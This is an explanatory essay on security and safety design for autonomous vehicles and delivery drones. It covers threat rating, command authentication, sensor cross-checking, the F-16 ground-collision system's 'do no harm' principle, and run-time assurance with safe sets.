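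The other two methods produce odd results when the attacker needs physical access. One of them rates every such attack as very low. The other uses the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which multiplies scores for the attack vector (V), complexity (C), privileges required (P) and user interaction (U):

E = 8.22 × V × C × P × U.

V is 0.20 for any attack that needs physical access, and the other scores cannot exceed 0.77, 0.85 and 0.85. E is therefore at most 0.91, and the method rates anything up to 1.05 as very low. As Breier and Hou point out, a key shared by a whole fleet and readable through an open debug port (a connector that lets engineers read and control a chip) gets the same rating as a key inside a tested secure chip. This gap is serious because drones crash and thieves can steal them.

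The points method can distinguish the two cases, but its result depends heavily on who the attacker is and what access they have. Breier and Hou rated an attack in which an electromagnetic pulse makes a chip accept altered software. The first person to develop the attack scores 27 (very low feasibility), while someone who repeats it on a spare unit in a laboratory scores 11 (high). The person repeating it scores 15 (medium) with the access a workshop has, and 21 (low) if they have to remove a part from someone else's vehicle and put it back unnoticed.

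One proposal is to rate each attack as if the attacker were following published instructions, and to give the design no credit for resisting it until there is evidence that it does. This is cautious, but vehicles can stay in service for more than a decade, which is long enough for someone to publish instructions for a difficult attack.

### Requirements for the parcel release

*Risk Assessment Graphs* (2023) lists four ways to treat a risk: avoiding, reducing, sharing and accepting it. The operator could avoid this risk by removing the remote release command and letting the drone open the latch automatically at the planned point. Insurance would share the financial loss but would not protect the pedestrian. If the operator wants to keep the command so that staff can confirm the garden is clear, the engineers have to reduce the risk.

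The starting goal is for the drone to release a parcel only at the drop point authorised for that flight. Three narrower requirements can be tested, whereas "The latch shall be secure" would be useless because no test could show that a drone had failed it.

The first requirement is authentication. The fleet server signs each command with a private key, and the release controller checks the signature with the matching public key. A public key can verify signatures but cannot create them, so a thief who takes the drone apart finds nothing that would help forge a command. If the server and all the drones shared a single secret key instead, a thief could extract it from one drone and forge commands to the whole fleet.

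The second requirement is protection against replay, because an attacker could record a command and resend it with its signature still valid. Each command therefore includes the drone's identity, the flight number, a counter and an expiry time, and the signature covers all four. The controller accepts a command only if it has not expired and its counter is higher than the last one accepted. The stored counter has to survive a restart, or an attacker could reboot the controller and replay an old command.

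The expiry time deals with an attacker who records a command while jamming it. The drone has never received that command, so the counter alone would not block it. A two-second limit restricts how long the attacker can use it, but a drone at cruising speed covers 30 metres in that time. The limit also depends on a reliable clock. Hamad and Steinhorst describe attacks that disrupt clocks by delaying synchronisation messages without changing their content.

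Neither requirement stops an intruder who sends a command through the real server, because the server signs it properly. The third requirement is therefore an onboard check of the drop point. Before take-off, a separate planning system signs the flight plan with its own key, and the controller stores the plan. The controller opens the latch only if

d + e ≤ r,

where d is the measured distance from the planned drop point, e is the largest position error the engineers expect and r is the radius of the safe zone. If r is 6 metres and e is 3 metres, the drone has to measure its position as within 3 metres of the point. It also has to be below 8 metres and almost stationary. A parcel released at cruising height and speed would land about 48 metres further on, so checking the position alone would not be enough.

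| Requirement | Test | Remaining risk |
|---|---|---|
| Only a correctly signed command opens the latch | Send unsigned, altered and wrongly signed commands, then a valid one | Someone steals the private key or misuses the server |
| An old command does not open the latch | Replay commands on the same flight, on the next flight, after a restart and to another drone; send an expired command | A delay of under two seconds, or a false clock |
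| The latch opens only at the planned point | Send valid commands inside and outside the zone, too high, while moving, and with an altered or missing plan | False position signals, a wrong address in the plan, or a person under the drone |

Each test should start from a state in which the other two checks would pass. Otherwise, the counter might block a command that the signature check should have rejected, and the engineers would not notice that the signature check was broken.

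ISO/SAE distinguish verification, which confirms that a product meets its written requirements, from validation, which confirms that the security goals are adequate and that the product achieves them. The drone could pass every test in the table and still fail validation if the operator's map was out of date and the safe zone extended over a pavement.

### Evidence that a protection works

Testing a controller only with bad commands doesn't show whether its hardware can withstand an attack. In a fault-injection test, engineers disturb the chip's power supply just as it checks a signature, to see if it skips the check. Equipment for this starts at tens of dollars, according to Breier and Hou, so an attacker could afford it too. They also note that safety features alone do not make a chip resistant to these attacks. Researchers have successfully attacked even paired processors certified to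 the highest car safety level this way.

A supplier's description of its countermeasures is not enough either. Breier and Hou cite a cipher that used a parity bit to detect a single altered bit. This protection failed against lasers, which typically change several neighbouring bits at once. Breier and Hou would require test results from production-like hardware when the impact is major or severe and the attack either spreads beyond one vehicle or defeats a check that other protections depend on. Attacks on the checks of the drone's start-up software and updates meet these conditions. Giving each vehicle its own keys can reduce the testing needed, because a stolen key then affects only one vehicle.

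Testing everything would cost too much, so Breier and Hou recommend closing an attacker's easiest route first. Studying how a chip's power consumption might leak a key is of little use if anyone can read the same key through a debug port. They reviewed ten published attacks on car components and found that seven used a debug, programming, start-up, diagnostic or update mechanism, while only four attacked a cryptographic computation. The sample is small and selective, but it supports checking the debug port before paying for a specialist laboratory.

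### Architectural measures

The parcel requirements assume that the release controller runs the intended software and that no other component can open the latch. The architecture has to ensure both.

Separation means keeping driving functions on a different network from entertainment and connectivity. A gateway between the two passes only the messages on a fixed list, so the passenger screen can receive the car's speed but cannot send a brake command. The gateway is meant to close the route the Jeep researchers took from the radio unit to the brakes. *Autonomous Vehicle* (Chattopadhyay and Lam, 2018) cites the Audi A8 as a car that keeps its wireless equipment behind a secure gateway. An attacker can still exploit a flaw in the gateway or misuse a message it has to let through.

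Least privilege means giving each component only the permissions it needs. The drone's camera software does not need to operate the latch, so an intruder who takes over the camera should not be able to open the latch. Hamad and Steinhorst add that permissions should depend on what the vehicle is doing. A car might accept a diagnostic command in a workshop but refuse the same command on a motorway.

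Secure start-up prevents a machine from running altered software after a restart. A small program stored in read-only memory checks the signature of the next program before running it. That program checks the one after it, and so on. Secure start-up does not stop an attacker from exploiting a flaw in genuine software while it is running.

The vehicle uses the same kind of check on signed updates to reject software from an impostor. It also has to refuse old versions, because an attacker could otherwise install a genuine release with a known flaw. An attacker who steals the signing key, or alters the software before the company signs it, can produce a malicious update that passes the signature check on every vehicle in the fleet.

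Intrusion detection looks for signs that the other measures have failed. Many messages on a car's internal network repeat on a fixed schedule, so software can flag brake messages that arrive too often. Other monitors check whether the vehicle's movement matches the commands to its motors and brakes. False alarms are a problem, because a detector that wrongly flags one message in a million would raise one about every eight minutes on a network carrying 2,000 messages a second. *Risk-Aware Human-in-the-Loop Framework with Adaptive Intrusion Response for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that most research treats detection separately from control, which leaves open what the vehicle should do after an alarm.

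Tamper-evident logs help investigators find out what happened. The software computes a fingerprint of each record with a hash function, which turns any amount of data into a short code. Each fingerprint also includes the previous one:

fingerprint(n) = H(fingerprint(n − 1), record(n)).

If the drone sends the latest fingerprint to its operator every minute, an intruder cannot rewrite an earlier record without causing a mismatch. The log could therefore help investigators tell a forged release command from a broken latch. It does not prevent an attack, and an intruder who controls the drone can still write false records from then on.

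### Cross-checking sensors

The drop-point check depends on the drone's position estimate, and signatures cannot protect a sensor from false physical signals. *Security by Design Issues in Autonomous Vehicles* (Higgins, Jha and colleagues, 2025) recommends comparing sensors whose readings have a known relationship. If the satellite receiver shows that the drone moved 20 metres sideways in a second, but the motion sensors registered no acceleration, at least one of them is wrong.

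This works only if one attack is unlikely to fool both sensors. The chance of fooling both is

P(first fooled) × P(second fooled, given that the first is fooled).

Suppose that a false satellite signal fools one receiver 60 percent of the time. A second receiver beside it picks up the same signal, so it will nearly always be fooled as well, and the chance of fooling both stays close to 60 percent. Now suppose that the second sensor is a camera that matches the ground below against stored images. It does not receive satellite signals, so the attack leaves it with only its ordinary error rate. If that is 2 percent, the chance that both are wrong falls to

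0.60 × 0.02 = 0.012, or 1.2 percent.

To protect navigation, Chattopadhyay and Lam suggest a supplementary GPS system or a way of detecting spoofing. A second receiver would help if the first one failed, but without spoofing detection both could follow the same false signal.

Even different kinds of sources can fail together. Higgins and colleagues describe an attacker who sends a car false satellite signals and alters messages from nearby vehicles to match the false position. An attacker who knows how a vehicle compares its readings can often design false data that passes the comparison, but usually has to compromise several sensors at once.

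An attacker could also shift the drone's estimated position slowly. Motion sensors drift, so the monitor has to tolerate some disagreement between sensors. If it accepts a drift of half a metre per second, an attacker could shift the estimate by 30 metres in a minute without triggering an alarm, which is enough to move a drop from a garden to the road. A fixed landmark, such as a printed marker that the customer puts on the lawn, would limit the drift, though someone could copy or move the marker. For every pair of sensors, engineers should therefore look for a single action that would fool both, and then try it on the real machine.

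### Delay, weight and power

A common type of digital signature takes up 64 bytes, while a message on a traditional car network carries at most 8. Signing a brake command this way would take eight extra messages. Cars can instead use a much shorter authentication code, based on a secret key that the sender and receiver share. With a 24-bit code, a random guess succeeds about once in 16.8 million attempts. But storing the key in the receiving unit gives attackers a reason to steal it from there. The drone's latch can use the full signature, because a delay of a few milliseconds does not matter while the drone is hovering.

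Weight matters much more for a drone than for a car. Suppose that a five-kilogram drone uses 1,000 watts to hover and has a 300 watt-hour battery, which gives it 18 minutes. The engineers add a camera and processor for checking its position, which together weigh 100 grams and use 10 watts. The power needed to hover rises roughly with weight to the power of 1.5, so the total becomes

1,000 × (5.1 ÷ 5)^1.5 + 10 ≈ 1,040 watts.

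Hovering time falls by around 40 seconds, to about 17.3 minutes. Carrying the equipment takes three times as much power as running it. The extra weight would make almost no difference to a robotaxi.

### Updates and re-testing

Security work continues after the vehicle goes on sale. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (2025) notes that engineers must update the threat analysis throughout a vehicle's life because threats change. A newly published attack on one chip can make them reassess every product that contains that chip. Each patch also requires more testing, since a change to a drone's radio software, for example, might delay a command until it expires.

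Some components are difficult to patch. Hamad and Steinhorst point out that many simple devices cannot receive updates over the air, and that a supplier may go out of business without handing over responsibility for its software. They suggest limiting how far an outdated component can interact with critical ones. A car can also lose contact with its manufacturer. Higgins and colleagues warn that a car in a tunnel cannot compare its software with the manufacturer's copy. They propose making the software read-only until the connection returns.

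Blocking old versions makes it harder to recover from a faulty release, because vehicles will not install the previous one. The company can sign the old software again under a higher version number, but only if that software has no dangerous flaw.

Patching is harder still for a certified aircraft. The regulator approves a particular design, including its software, so the manufacturer must work out which functions a change affects, repeat the relevant tests and sometimes obtain a new approval. Meanwhile, the operator must choose between grounding the fleet and flying with a known flaw. Engineers can make this dilemma less likely by putting software that needs frequent patches, such as the radio's, on a different computer from the flight controls. In the parcel example, the operator could also switch off remote release until the repair was ready.

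### Do autonomous vehicles need their own security framework?

Chattopadhyay and Lam argued in 2018 that engineers poorly understood security by design for autonomous vehicles and rarely practised it. They wanted a framework for the whole vehicle, with clear perimeters and a defined set of trusted parties, instead of a separate fix for each attack.

Others doubt that a perimeter is enough. An office firewall only has to hold until staff can respond, but a driverless car or drone has nobody on board to respond. Hamad and Steinhorst want each vehicle to be able to react by itself. They also favour a "zero trust" approach, in which no component trusts another just because both are inside the vehicle. *Assured Autonomy Survey* (Rouff and Watkins, 2022) makes a similar point about faults: an autonomous system has to detect and deal with bad sensor data because a person may not be available to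 do it.

The opposing view is that established engineering would be sufficient if companies applied it properly, without a new theory of autonomous vehicles. The ISO/SAE standard, published three years after Chattopadhyay and Lam's paper, covers layered defences, monitoring and incident response. The parcel example needed only signatures, counters and a distance check, none of which is new. Better separation would have made the Jeep attack much harder, and a proper identity check would have made the Subaru attack much harder.

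A specialised framework can also miss attacks. Chattopadhyay and Lam left sensor spoofing out of theirs. They counted it as physical tampering because the sensors sit inside the vehicle's physical perimeter, but the laser and satellite experiments worked without anyone touching the vehicle. An ordinary TARA that listed the position estimate as an asset would have included such attacks.

The established methods need some changes, however. One method, from the European research project EVITA, includes a rating for how well a driver could avoid an accident. Abouelnaga and Jakobs apply it to false speed-limit messages and assume that a sensible human response could prevent a crash. For a robotaxi, engineers would have to show that the software could do the same.

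Benyahya and colleagues try to solve this by adding the level of automation to the feasibility score. That seems to be the wrong place for it, because a forged release command is equally easy to send whether or not a supervisor is watching. A supervisor may be able to limit the harm, which is a reason to consider human control when rating impact. They demonstrated their method by analysing a reference vehicle at the design stage, which cannot show that the method prevents more attacks in practice.

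The larger gap is that, according to *Autonomous Cyber Defense in Connected Vehicles* (2026), no existing automotive security standard specifies which actions a vehicle's software may take against an attack without human authorisation. The paper proposes software that discards suspicious messages from other vehicles and can isolate their senders. Vehicles send these messages every 100 milliseconds, which leaves no time for a person to approve each decision. The paper suggests that early versions of the software may still have to alert a person and wait for confirmation, even though the delay would make them much less effective.

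## The "do no harm" principle

Software that responds to an attack without waiting for a person needs a rule for when not to act. In engineering, "do no harm" means that a protective function must not leave the situation worse than it would have been without that function. An automatic brake violates the rule if it stops a car for a fake obstacle and a lorry hits the car from behind. The most precise version of the rule comes from military aviation, where engineers spent three decades on a system that takes control of a fighter jet for a few seconds to keep it from hitting the ground.

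### The F-16's ground-collision system

The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) is designed to prevent accidents in which a working aircraft flies into the ground, often because the pilot is disoriented or has passed out in a tight turn. Weber's *Auto GCAS-ACAS-ICAS* (2024) attributes 75 percent of F-16 pilot deaths to such accidents. Earlier systems only sounded a warning, which an unconscious pilot cannot act on. A US defence study in 2005–06 found that the accident rate had not changed despite numerous warning systems, according to *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust* by Niedober, Ho and colleagues.

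Auto GCAS uses motion sensors to locate the aircraft on a stored terrain map. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if a recovery began now, and compares that path with the ground ahead. If the path comes too close to the terrain, the software rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5g, or five times the force of gravity. It hands control back to the pilot once the aircraft is sure to clear the ground.

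*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a student pilot who passed out over Arizona in May 2016 while turning at nearly 9g. His jet dropped from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. His instructor, watching from another aircraft, called on him three times to recover. At the third call, Auto GCAS took over and pulled the jet out of its dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

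The system's requirements are ranked: do no harm, do not interfere, prevent collisions. Hobbs and colleagues report that putting collision prevention last was critical to the system's acceptance. The FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System* describes an open-source version for civil aircraft that shows the practical effect of this ranking. The software does nothing unless it can confirm that the danger is real and that acting would make things safer.

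### The detailed requirements

The table summarises the requirements that Hobbs and colleagues list under the first two headings.

| Heading | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Do no harm | A recovery must not injure the pilot, damage the aircraft or leave it uncontrollable |
| Do no harm | The pilot can interrupt a recovery, or start one by hand |
| Do no harm | Monitors check the supporting subsystems, and no recovery starts while one of them has a fault |
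| Do no harm | The system returns to service when the fault clears |
| Do no harm | No recovery starts during aerial refuelling, at very low speed or when the nose is too high relative to the airflow |
| Do not interfere | No recovery starts during a landing |
| Do not interfere | The pilot can switch the system off or choose the level of protection |
| Do not interfere | The system tells the pilot when a recovery starts and ends, and records it |
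| Do not interfere | The terrain map is accurate enough to avoid needless recoveries |

Without the rule about subsystem faults, a navigation unit that wrongly reported the aircraft was upside down could make the software roll it onto its back to "level" the wings. The pull-up would then drive it into the ground. To catch such faults, software can check that each component keeps sending a regular "heartbeat" signal and that its readings fall within a reasonable range. These checks are better at detecting broken parts than attacks, because a forged reading within the normal range would pass both.

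The pilot's right to interrupt covers situations the software has no data on, such as another jet directly overhead. *Nuisance-free Ground Collision Avoidance Design with Adaptive Exponential Control Barrier Functions* (Altunkaya and Özkol, 2025) treats this right as one of three parts of "do no harm", along with avoiding damage and loss of control. Altunkaya and Özkol added a software layer that checks each recovery command against the aircraft's limits, so that a pull-up cannot stall the wings or overstress the airframe. Their design avoided the ground in 849 of 850 simulated dives, but they have not reported testing it in flight.

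"Do not interfere" depends mainly on timing. In flight tests in the 1990s, pilots flew towards the ground at different speeds and angles and pulled up when they reached their comfort limit. They then rated their anxiety, which helped show whether they had pulled up sooner or later than they meant to. The engineers concluded that an automatic recovery would not bother pilots if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment the aircraft could still clear the ground. By then, an alert pilot would already have pulled up.

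An F-16 flying at 400 knots covers about 300 metres in 1.5 seconds. Niedober and colleagues explain that all the system's errors, including those in the terrain map, the sensors and the predicted recovery path, have to fit within that time. If the errors required a two-second margin, the engineers would have to choose between a system that annoys pilots and one that sometimes lets the aircraft hit the ground. Pilots who need to fly very low can select a mode with smaller margins, which gives them less protection.

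### Lives saved

Hobbs and Li (2023), in *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control*, credit the system with saving 13 pilots in 12 F-16s since the autumn of 2014. That already exceeds a projection, quoted by Altunkaya and Özkol, of nine pilots saved over the F-16's remaining service life. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, two F-16 pilots died in ground collisions in the last two months of 2014, when the Air Force had just begun fitting the system. The FAA VAIL Project says the F-16 has had no such accident in the more than eight years since installation.

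Counting a save means judging that the pilot would otherwise have hit the ground. That judgement is easy to accept for the unconscious student in Arizona, but a distracted pilot might have pulled up in time. The count also covers only prevented collisions, not needless recoveries, so it cannot show whether the system meets the two higher-ranked requirements.

Tests that ended in 2010 provide some evidence on harm. Over 103 flights, the system made 1,670 automatic recoveries without a failure, as Air Combat Command reports. If those recoveries were independent and typical of real use, the true failure rate is probably below

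3 ÷ 1,670 ≈ 0.18 percent,

using a standard rule for the upper 95 percent limit when a test has produced no failures. This is good evidence that a recovery works once it starts. It does not measure how often one starts without good reason.

The system has since spread beyond the F-16. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* dates its introduction on the F-35 to 2019, and the US Navy will begin fitting it to two more aircraft types, according to Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s*.

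Civil experience is much more limited. LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024), in *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS)*, report few needless activations when an experimental version flew with a commercially available autopilot for 61.3 hours over 53 flights. A trial of that length would have had only about a 6 percent chance of revealing a dangerous fault that occurs on average once in 1,000 hours.

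### Why pilots left it switched on

Because pilots can turn Auto GCAS off, it saves lives only if they trust it. For *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Lyons, Ho and colleagues surveyed and interviewed 15 test pilots at Edwards Air Force Base in California. The pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. One pilot in research on the system thought a single needless recovery would probably make pilots switch it off.

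The test pilots also liked the recovery manoeuvre, which matched their training. They liked a pair of arrows on the cockpit display that move together as a recovery approaches. The pilots knew that the designers expected the system to prevent about 98 percent of these collisions. When Niedober and colleagues asked how much automation people would accept, 80 percent of the engineers and 65 percent of the pilots chose the same level on a ten-point scale. At that level, the computer does the whole job and then has to tell the human what it did.

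Lyons and colleagues warn that pilots may also trust the system too much and fly more aggressively because they expect it to save them. The arrows could make this worse by showing pilots how close to the ground they can go.

These findings come from a small group of test pilots who had seen the system work many times. Mark Skoog of NASA, who co-wrote the study, had also helped develop such systems. A robotaxi passenger cannot switch off the car's emergency braking, so the operator's trust in it matters more than the passenger's. If the operator's engineers grow tired of false alarms, they could disable the function in every car at once.

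### Other meanings of "do no harm"

Non-maleficence is one of four principles that medical ethicists have long used, alongside doing good, justice and respect for people's autonomy. *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems* (Porter, Habli and colleagues, 2022) applies all four to an imaginary robotaxi service. It defines non-maleficence as causing no *unjustified* harm to anyone affected. A service could cause some harm and still be acceptable if its benefits justified the harm and the risks were shared fairly. This definition covers privacy and discrimination as well as injury, so it applies to a whole service, unlike the F-16 requirement, which applies to one function.

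For makers of connected devices, "first do no harm" is a promise about company conduct. In 2016, the volunteer security group I Am The Cavalry published a *Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices*, modelled on the doctors' oath. Manufacturers who take it promise to design for security, work with outside researchers who find flaws, keep evidence for investigations, contain failures and supply updates promptly. A company could keep all five promises and still sell a device that reacts badly to a false alarm.

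The industrial-control standard IEC 62443 has a rule closer to the F-16's. Security measures must not adversely affect a plant's essential functions unless a risk assessment supports an exception. Essential functions are those that protect health, safety and the environment and keep the equipment available. For example, several wrong passwords should not lock out a control-room operator who may need to shut down a chemical reactor, although the same lockout would be good practice in an office.

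Suppose a robotaxi's intrusion detector flags suspicious messages from the unit that controls the brakes. Cutting the unit off would violate the industrial rule if the car could then no longer brake. Under the F-16 rule, engineers would compare that outcome with what would happen without the detector, which might be worse if an attacker was already using the unit to disable the brakes. Under the ethical principle, they would also ask who would get hurt. The manufacturer's promise matters later, when investigators need the car's records and the rest of the fleet needs an update.

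### When intervening is worth the risk

The argument for restraint is that a protective function that can take control of a vehicle may act on faulty or forged inputs, and a wrong intervention can cause a new accident. The function should therefore intervene only when doing so is sufficiently likely to help, though it is hard to decide how likely is enough.

Take a robotaxi whose emergency brake receives a warning of an obstacle. Suppose that ignoring a genuine hazard costs 1, on a scale of average harm, and that braking hard for no reason costs 0.3 because a following car may crash into the robotaxi. Suppose also that braking always works when the hazard is real. If the warning is genuine with probability p, the expected costs are

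ignoring the warning: p × 1

braking: (1 − p) × 0.3.

Braking costs less when (1 − p) × 0.3 is smaller than p, which means

p > 0.3 ÷ 1.3 ≈ 0.23, or 23 percent.

The car should therefore brake for many warnings that are probably false. At p = 0.3, for instance, the average harm is 0.30 if the car ignores the warning and 0.21 if it brakes. The car can be "confident of improving matters" without being confident that the hazard exists.

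The break-even point depends on how much harm a needless intervention does. If that cost is c, the point is c ÷ (1 + c). These examples again use assumed costs:

| Protective action | Cost when needless | Break-even probability |
|---|---|---|
| Lift doors reopen | 0.01 | 1% |
| Car brakes hard in traffic | 0.3 | 23% |
| Drone stops its rotors over a street | 1 | 50% |

Hobbs and colleagues make the same comparison without numbers. Lifts can tolerate many false alarms, because people can usually take the stairs, but false alarms in a fighter jet disrupt its mission. They recommend studying each system to find acceptable rates of false alarms and missed hazards.

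The break-even point also rises if braking doesn't always work, so braking then requires stronger evidence that the hazard is real. If braking prevents only 60 percent of genuine accidents, the break-even point becomes 0.3 ÷ (0.3 + 0.6), or 33 percent.

### How forged warnings change the calculation

Suppose the fleet's cars normally receive 100 warnings, of which 40 are genuine. Each warning has a 40 percent chance of being genuine, so the cars should brake. An attacker then adds 100 forged warnings that the software cannot tell from the others. Now only 40 of the 200 warnings, or 20 percent, are genuine. This is below the break-even point, so the cars should no longer brake.

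| | Normal conditions | With 100 forged warnings |
|---|---|---|
| Genuine warnings | 40 of 100 | 40 of 200 |
| Cost of braking every time | 60 × 0.3 = 18 | 160 × 0.3 = 48 |
| Cost of ignoring every warning | 40 | 40 |

The attacker needs only 74 forged warnings to push the probability below 23 percent. Ignoring all warnings then costs the operator less than acting on them. Even so, the attack has raised the operator's lowest possible cost from 18 to 40, and the cars no longer brake for real pedestrians. "Do no harm" keeps the protective function from adding to the damage, but it does not restore the lost protection.

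Better evidence about each warning can restore it. Suppose that a second sensor, which the attack does not reach, confirms 90 percent of genuine hazards and 5 percent of false or forged ones. It would confirm 36 genuine warnings and 8 others, so a confirmed warning would be genuine about 82 percent of the time. If the cars braked only for confirmed warnings, the total cost would be

(8 × 0.3) + (4 × 1) = 6.4.

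That is lower than the cost before the attack.

A fleet-wide average can also mislead. If all 100 forged warnings came from one laser beside one junction, nearly every warning there might be false, while warnings elsewhere would be as reliable as before. Software that raised the threshold across the fleet would let one attacker make cars in another city less likely to brake. The operator should limit the change to that junction and send someone to look for the laser.

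The F-16 has another source of evidence in its pilot. The system waits until an alert pilot would have pulled up, which makes it more likely that the danger is real and that the pilot has missed it. A robotaxi has no driver to provide this evidence. Its emergency brake can wait until the main driving software has had time to react, but if both rely on the same sensor, a forged obstacle will fool both.

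### Who is in charge after the system stands down?

Standing down is reasonable in an F-16 because a pilot is normally there to fly it. Critics can object that the same rule would leave nobody in charge of a robotaxi or delivery drone.

The objection fails because protecting a vehicle is different from driving it. If a separate emergency brake detects a fault in its own sensor and switches itself off, the main software still drives the car. The passenger is then no worse off than in a car without that brake, which is all that "do no harm" requires of it. But the passenger has lost a layer of protection, so the car should drive more cautiously or end the trip.

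The objection is much stronger when the fault affects the main driving software, or a sensor that both systems use. The vehicle then has no neutral option, because carrying on is also a choice and stopping can injure people. Engineers therefore have to provide something simpler for the vehicle to switch to, instead of relying on switching off.

Hook and Skoog, in *Leveraging ASTM Industry Standard F3269-17*, describe such a design for an uncrewed aircraft weighing up to 115 pounds. An integrity manager checks the system's health and whether its data are consistent. If the data become unreliable, a second switch lets the safety monitors keep working under emergency conditions. The design also includes a forced-landing system. Hook and Skoog present an architecture, not trial results, so the design answers the objection only in principle.

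Hobbs and colleagues point out that a fallback can also enlarge the attack surface and add components that may fail. They advise against using one where a simple controller that engineers can test thoroughly would be enough.

### Faking a fault to switch protection off

A rule that turns protection off when something is wrong gives attackers a new target. An attacker who can trigger a false report of sensor failure does not have to forge an obstacle or defeat the emergency brake. The F-16's published requirements, for example, list the conditions that block a recovery. On a civil aircraft with similar rules, someone who could forge a low airspeed reading might disable the protection without triggering an alarm.

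The fault monitor is worth keeping, because without it ordinary faults would cause the wrong interventions it was meant to prevent. Engineers can make it harder to fool by cross-checking each condition that turns protection off. For example, a drone that seems to be flying too slowly for a recovery could compare its airspeed reading with its motor power and the movement of the ground below.

A vehicle that loses a protection should also change how it operates. A robotaxi without its emergency brake can slow down and leave larger gaps, which reduces the harm from any hazard it misses. It should alert its operator too. An attacker could exploit this response to slow traffic, but that is usually less harmful than hiding a pedestrian from a car at full speed.

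The F-16's Auto GCAS leaves its failed state once the fault has gone, which makes sense for a sensor that recovers. If a car followed the same rule, an attacker could switch its protection off only at chosen moments, and the protection would be working whenever a technician checked it. After repeated unexplained faults, the car should stop in a safe place and stay there until someone has inspected it.

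### Harm from doing nothing

A machine can violate the "do no harm" principle by failing to act, though the phrase can sound like permission to do nothing. One of the novelist Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics forbids a robot to harm humanity "or, by inaction, allow humanity to come to harm", as quoted in Gourley and Melia's *A New Law of Robotics*. Most people would say that a robotaxi had done harm if it ignored a genuine warning and hit a child.

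The break-even calculation accounts for this by giving an ignored hazard a cost of 1. The objection does succeed against a stricter reading of the principle, which allows braking only when it is certain to cause no harm. In the example without an attacker, the cars would then ignore all 100 warnings, at a cost of 40, whereas braking for all of them would cost 18.

Engineers should not apply the F-16's ranking unchanged to driverless cars. The F-16's system puts "do not interfere" above preventing collisions partly because annoyed pilots would switch it off and lose all its protection. Robotaxi passengers cannot switch off their car's system. A needless stop still endangers other traffic, but engineers should estimate that danger from crash data rather than from fighter pilots' comfort.

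Inaction also tends to attract less blame than intervention. If an emergency brake causes a crash, investigators will find a command in its records, but if it fails to act, they may blame the driver, the pedestrian or the main software. A company worried about its reputation might therefore set the threshold for braking too high. If the system recorded the warnings it ignored as well as its interventions, outsiders could check for both kinds of error.

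### Whose harm counts?

The F-16 requirement mentions the pilot, the aircraft and its components, but not people on the ground, who also benefit when a jet doesn't crash. A robotaxi affects its passengers, people in other cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and one action can protect some of them while endangering others.

The choice of whom to count can change what the car does. Suppose that the 0.3 cost of needless braking consists of 0.1 for the robotaxi's passengers and 0.2 for people in the car behind. A company that counted only its passengers would set the break-even point at

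0.1 ÷ 1.1 ≈ 9 percent,

and not at 23 percent. If a warning had a 15 percent chance of being genuine, its cars would brake, and people in following cars would bear most of the risk. The opposite bias is also possible. A company that gave too little weight to pedestrians would brake too rarely.

The reply is to name the affected groups and estimate the harm to each before choosing a threshold. Porter and colleagues would also ask who benefits, since a passenger accepts some risk in return for a ride, while a pedestrian may bear risk without benefiting. Porter and colleagues call a service acceptable only if no affected group could reasonably object to it, and they want those groups to take part in the assessment. Engineers cannot determine by calculation alone whether a service meets this demanding test.

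Hook and Skoog's design includes a function they call a "moral compass", which sets out when safety comes before the mission and when human life comes before the aircraft. A delivery drone that followed it would sacrifice its parcel, and itself if necessary, to avoid hitting someone. These priorities are easier to agree on than how a robotaxi should weigh its passenger against a cyclist, a question they leave open.

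## Limiting what an untrusted controller can do

In run-time assurance, a complex controller proposes an action, and a simpler, verified mechanism either passes it on or replaces it before the vehicle breaks a safety limit. The F-16's ground-collision avoidance system works this way, with a pilot as the complex controller. In a robotaxi or delivery drone, the complex controller is the planning software, which may include neural networks whose behaviour engineers cannot fully predict.

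Proving such software safe by testing alone would take too long. Commercial aviation treats a failure as "extremely improbable" if it happens about once in a billion flight hours, according to Hobbs and colleagues. To demonstrate that rate with 95 percent confidence, a company would need about three billion failure-free flight hours. A thousand drones flying day and night would take more than 340 years to log them, and a major software update could require starting the test again. Regulators may accept a higher failure rate for a small drone, but even a rate a thousand times higher would take three million hours to demonstrate.

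With run-time assurance, engineers verify the simple mechanism and can then change the planner without repeating the verification. Hobbs and colleagues point out that engineers still need some confidence in the planner. A drone that the mechanism had to stop on every flight might be safe, but it would deliver few parcels.

### Constraint sets and safe sets

A vehicle's state, written x, is a list of numbers such as its position and speed. Engineers express each safety limit as a function φ that stays at or above zero while the vehicle respects the limit. The constraint set contains every state that respects all the limits at that moment:

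C_A = {x : φᵢ(x) ≥ 0 for every limit i}.

For a car driving towards a wall, φ can be the distance to the wall. Hobbs and colleagues imagine a car two feet from the wall, travelling at 100 mph. It is still in the constraint set because it has not hit the wall, but it will in about 14 milliseconds, and no brakes could prevent that.

The safe set, C_S, leaves out such states. It is a part of the constraint set that the vehicle can stay inside for all later time, given a suitable controller:

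if x(t₀) is in C_S, then x(t) is in C_S for all t ≥ t₀.

Mathematicians call this property forward invariance. For the car, the safe set contains the states in which it can still stop before the wall. If d is the distance to the wall, v the speed and a the strongest braking available, the condition is

h(x) = d − v²/(2a) ≥ 0.

At 100 mph, with braking of 8 m/s², the car needs about 125 metres to stop. At 130 metres from the wall, it is in the safe set. If it keeps the same speed, it leaves the safe set just over a tenth of a second later, although a passenger would notice no difference.

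The safe set depends on how hard the car can brake as well as where the wall is. If a wet road halves the available braking, the car needs 250 metres to stop, so a monitor set up for a dry road would act far too late.

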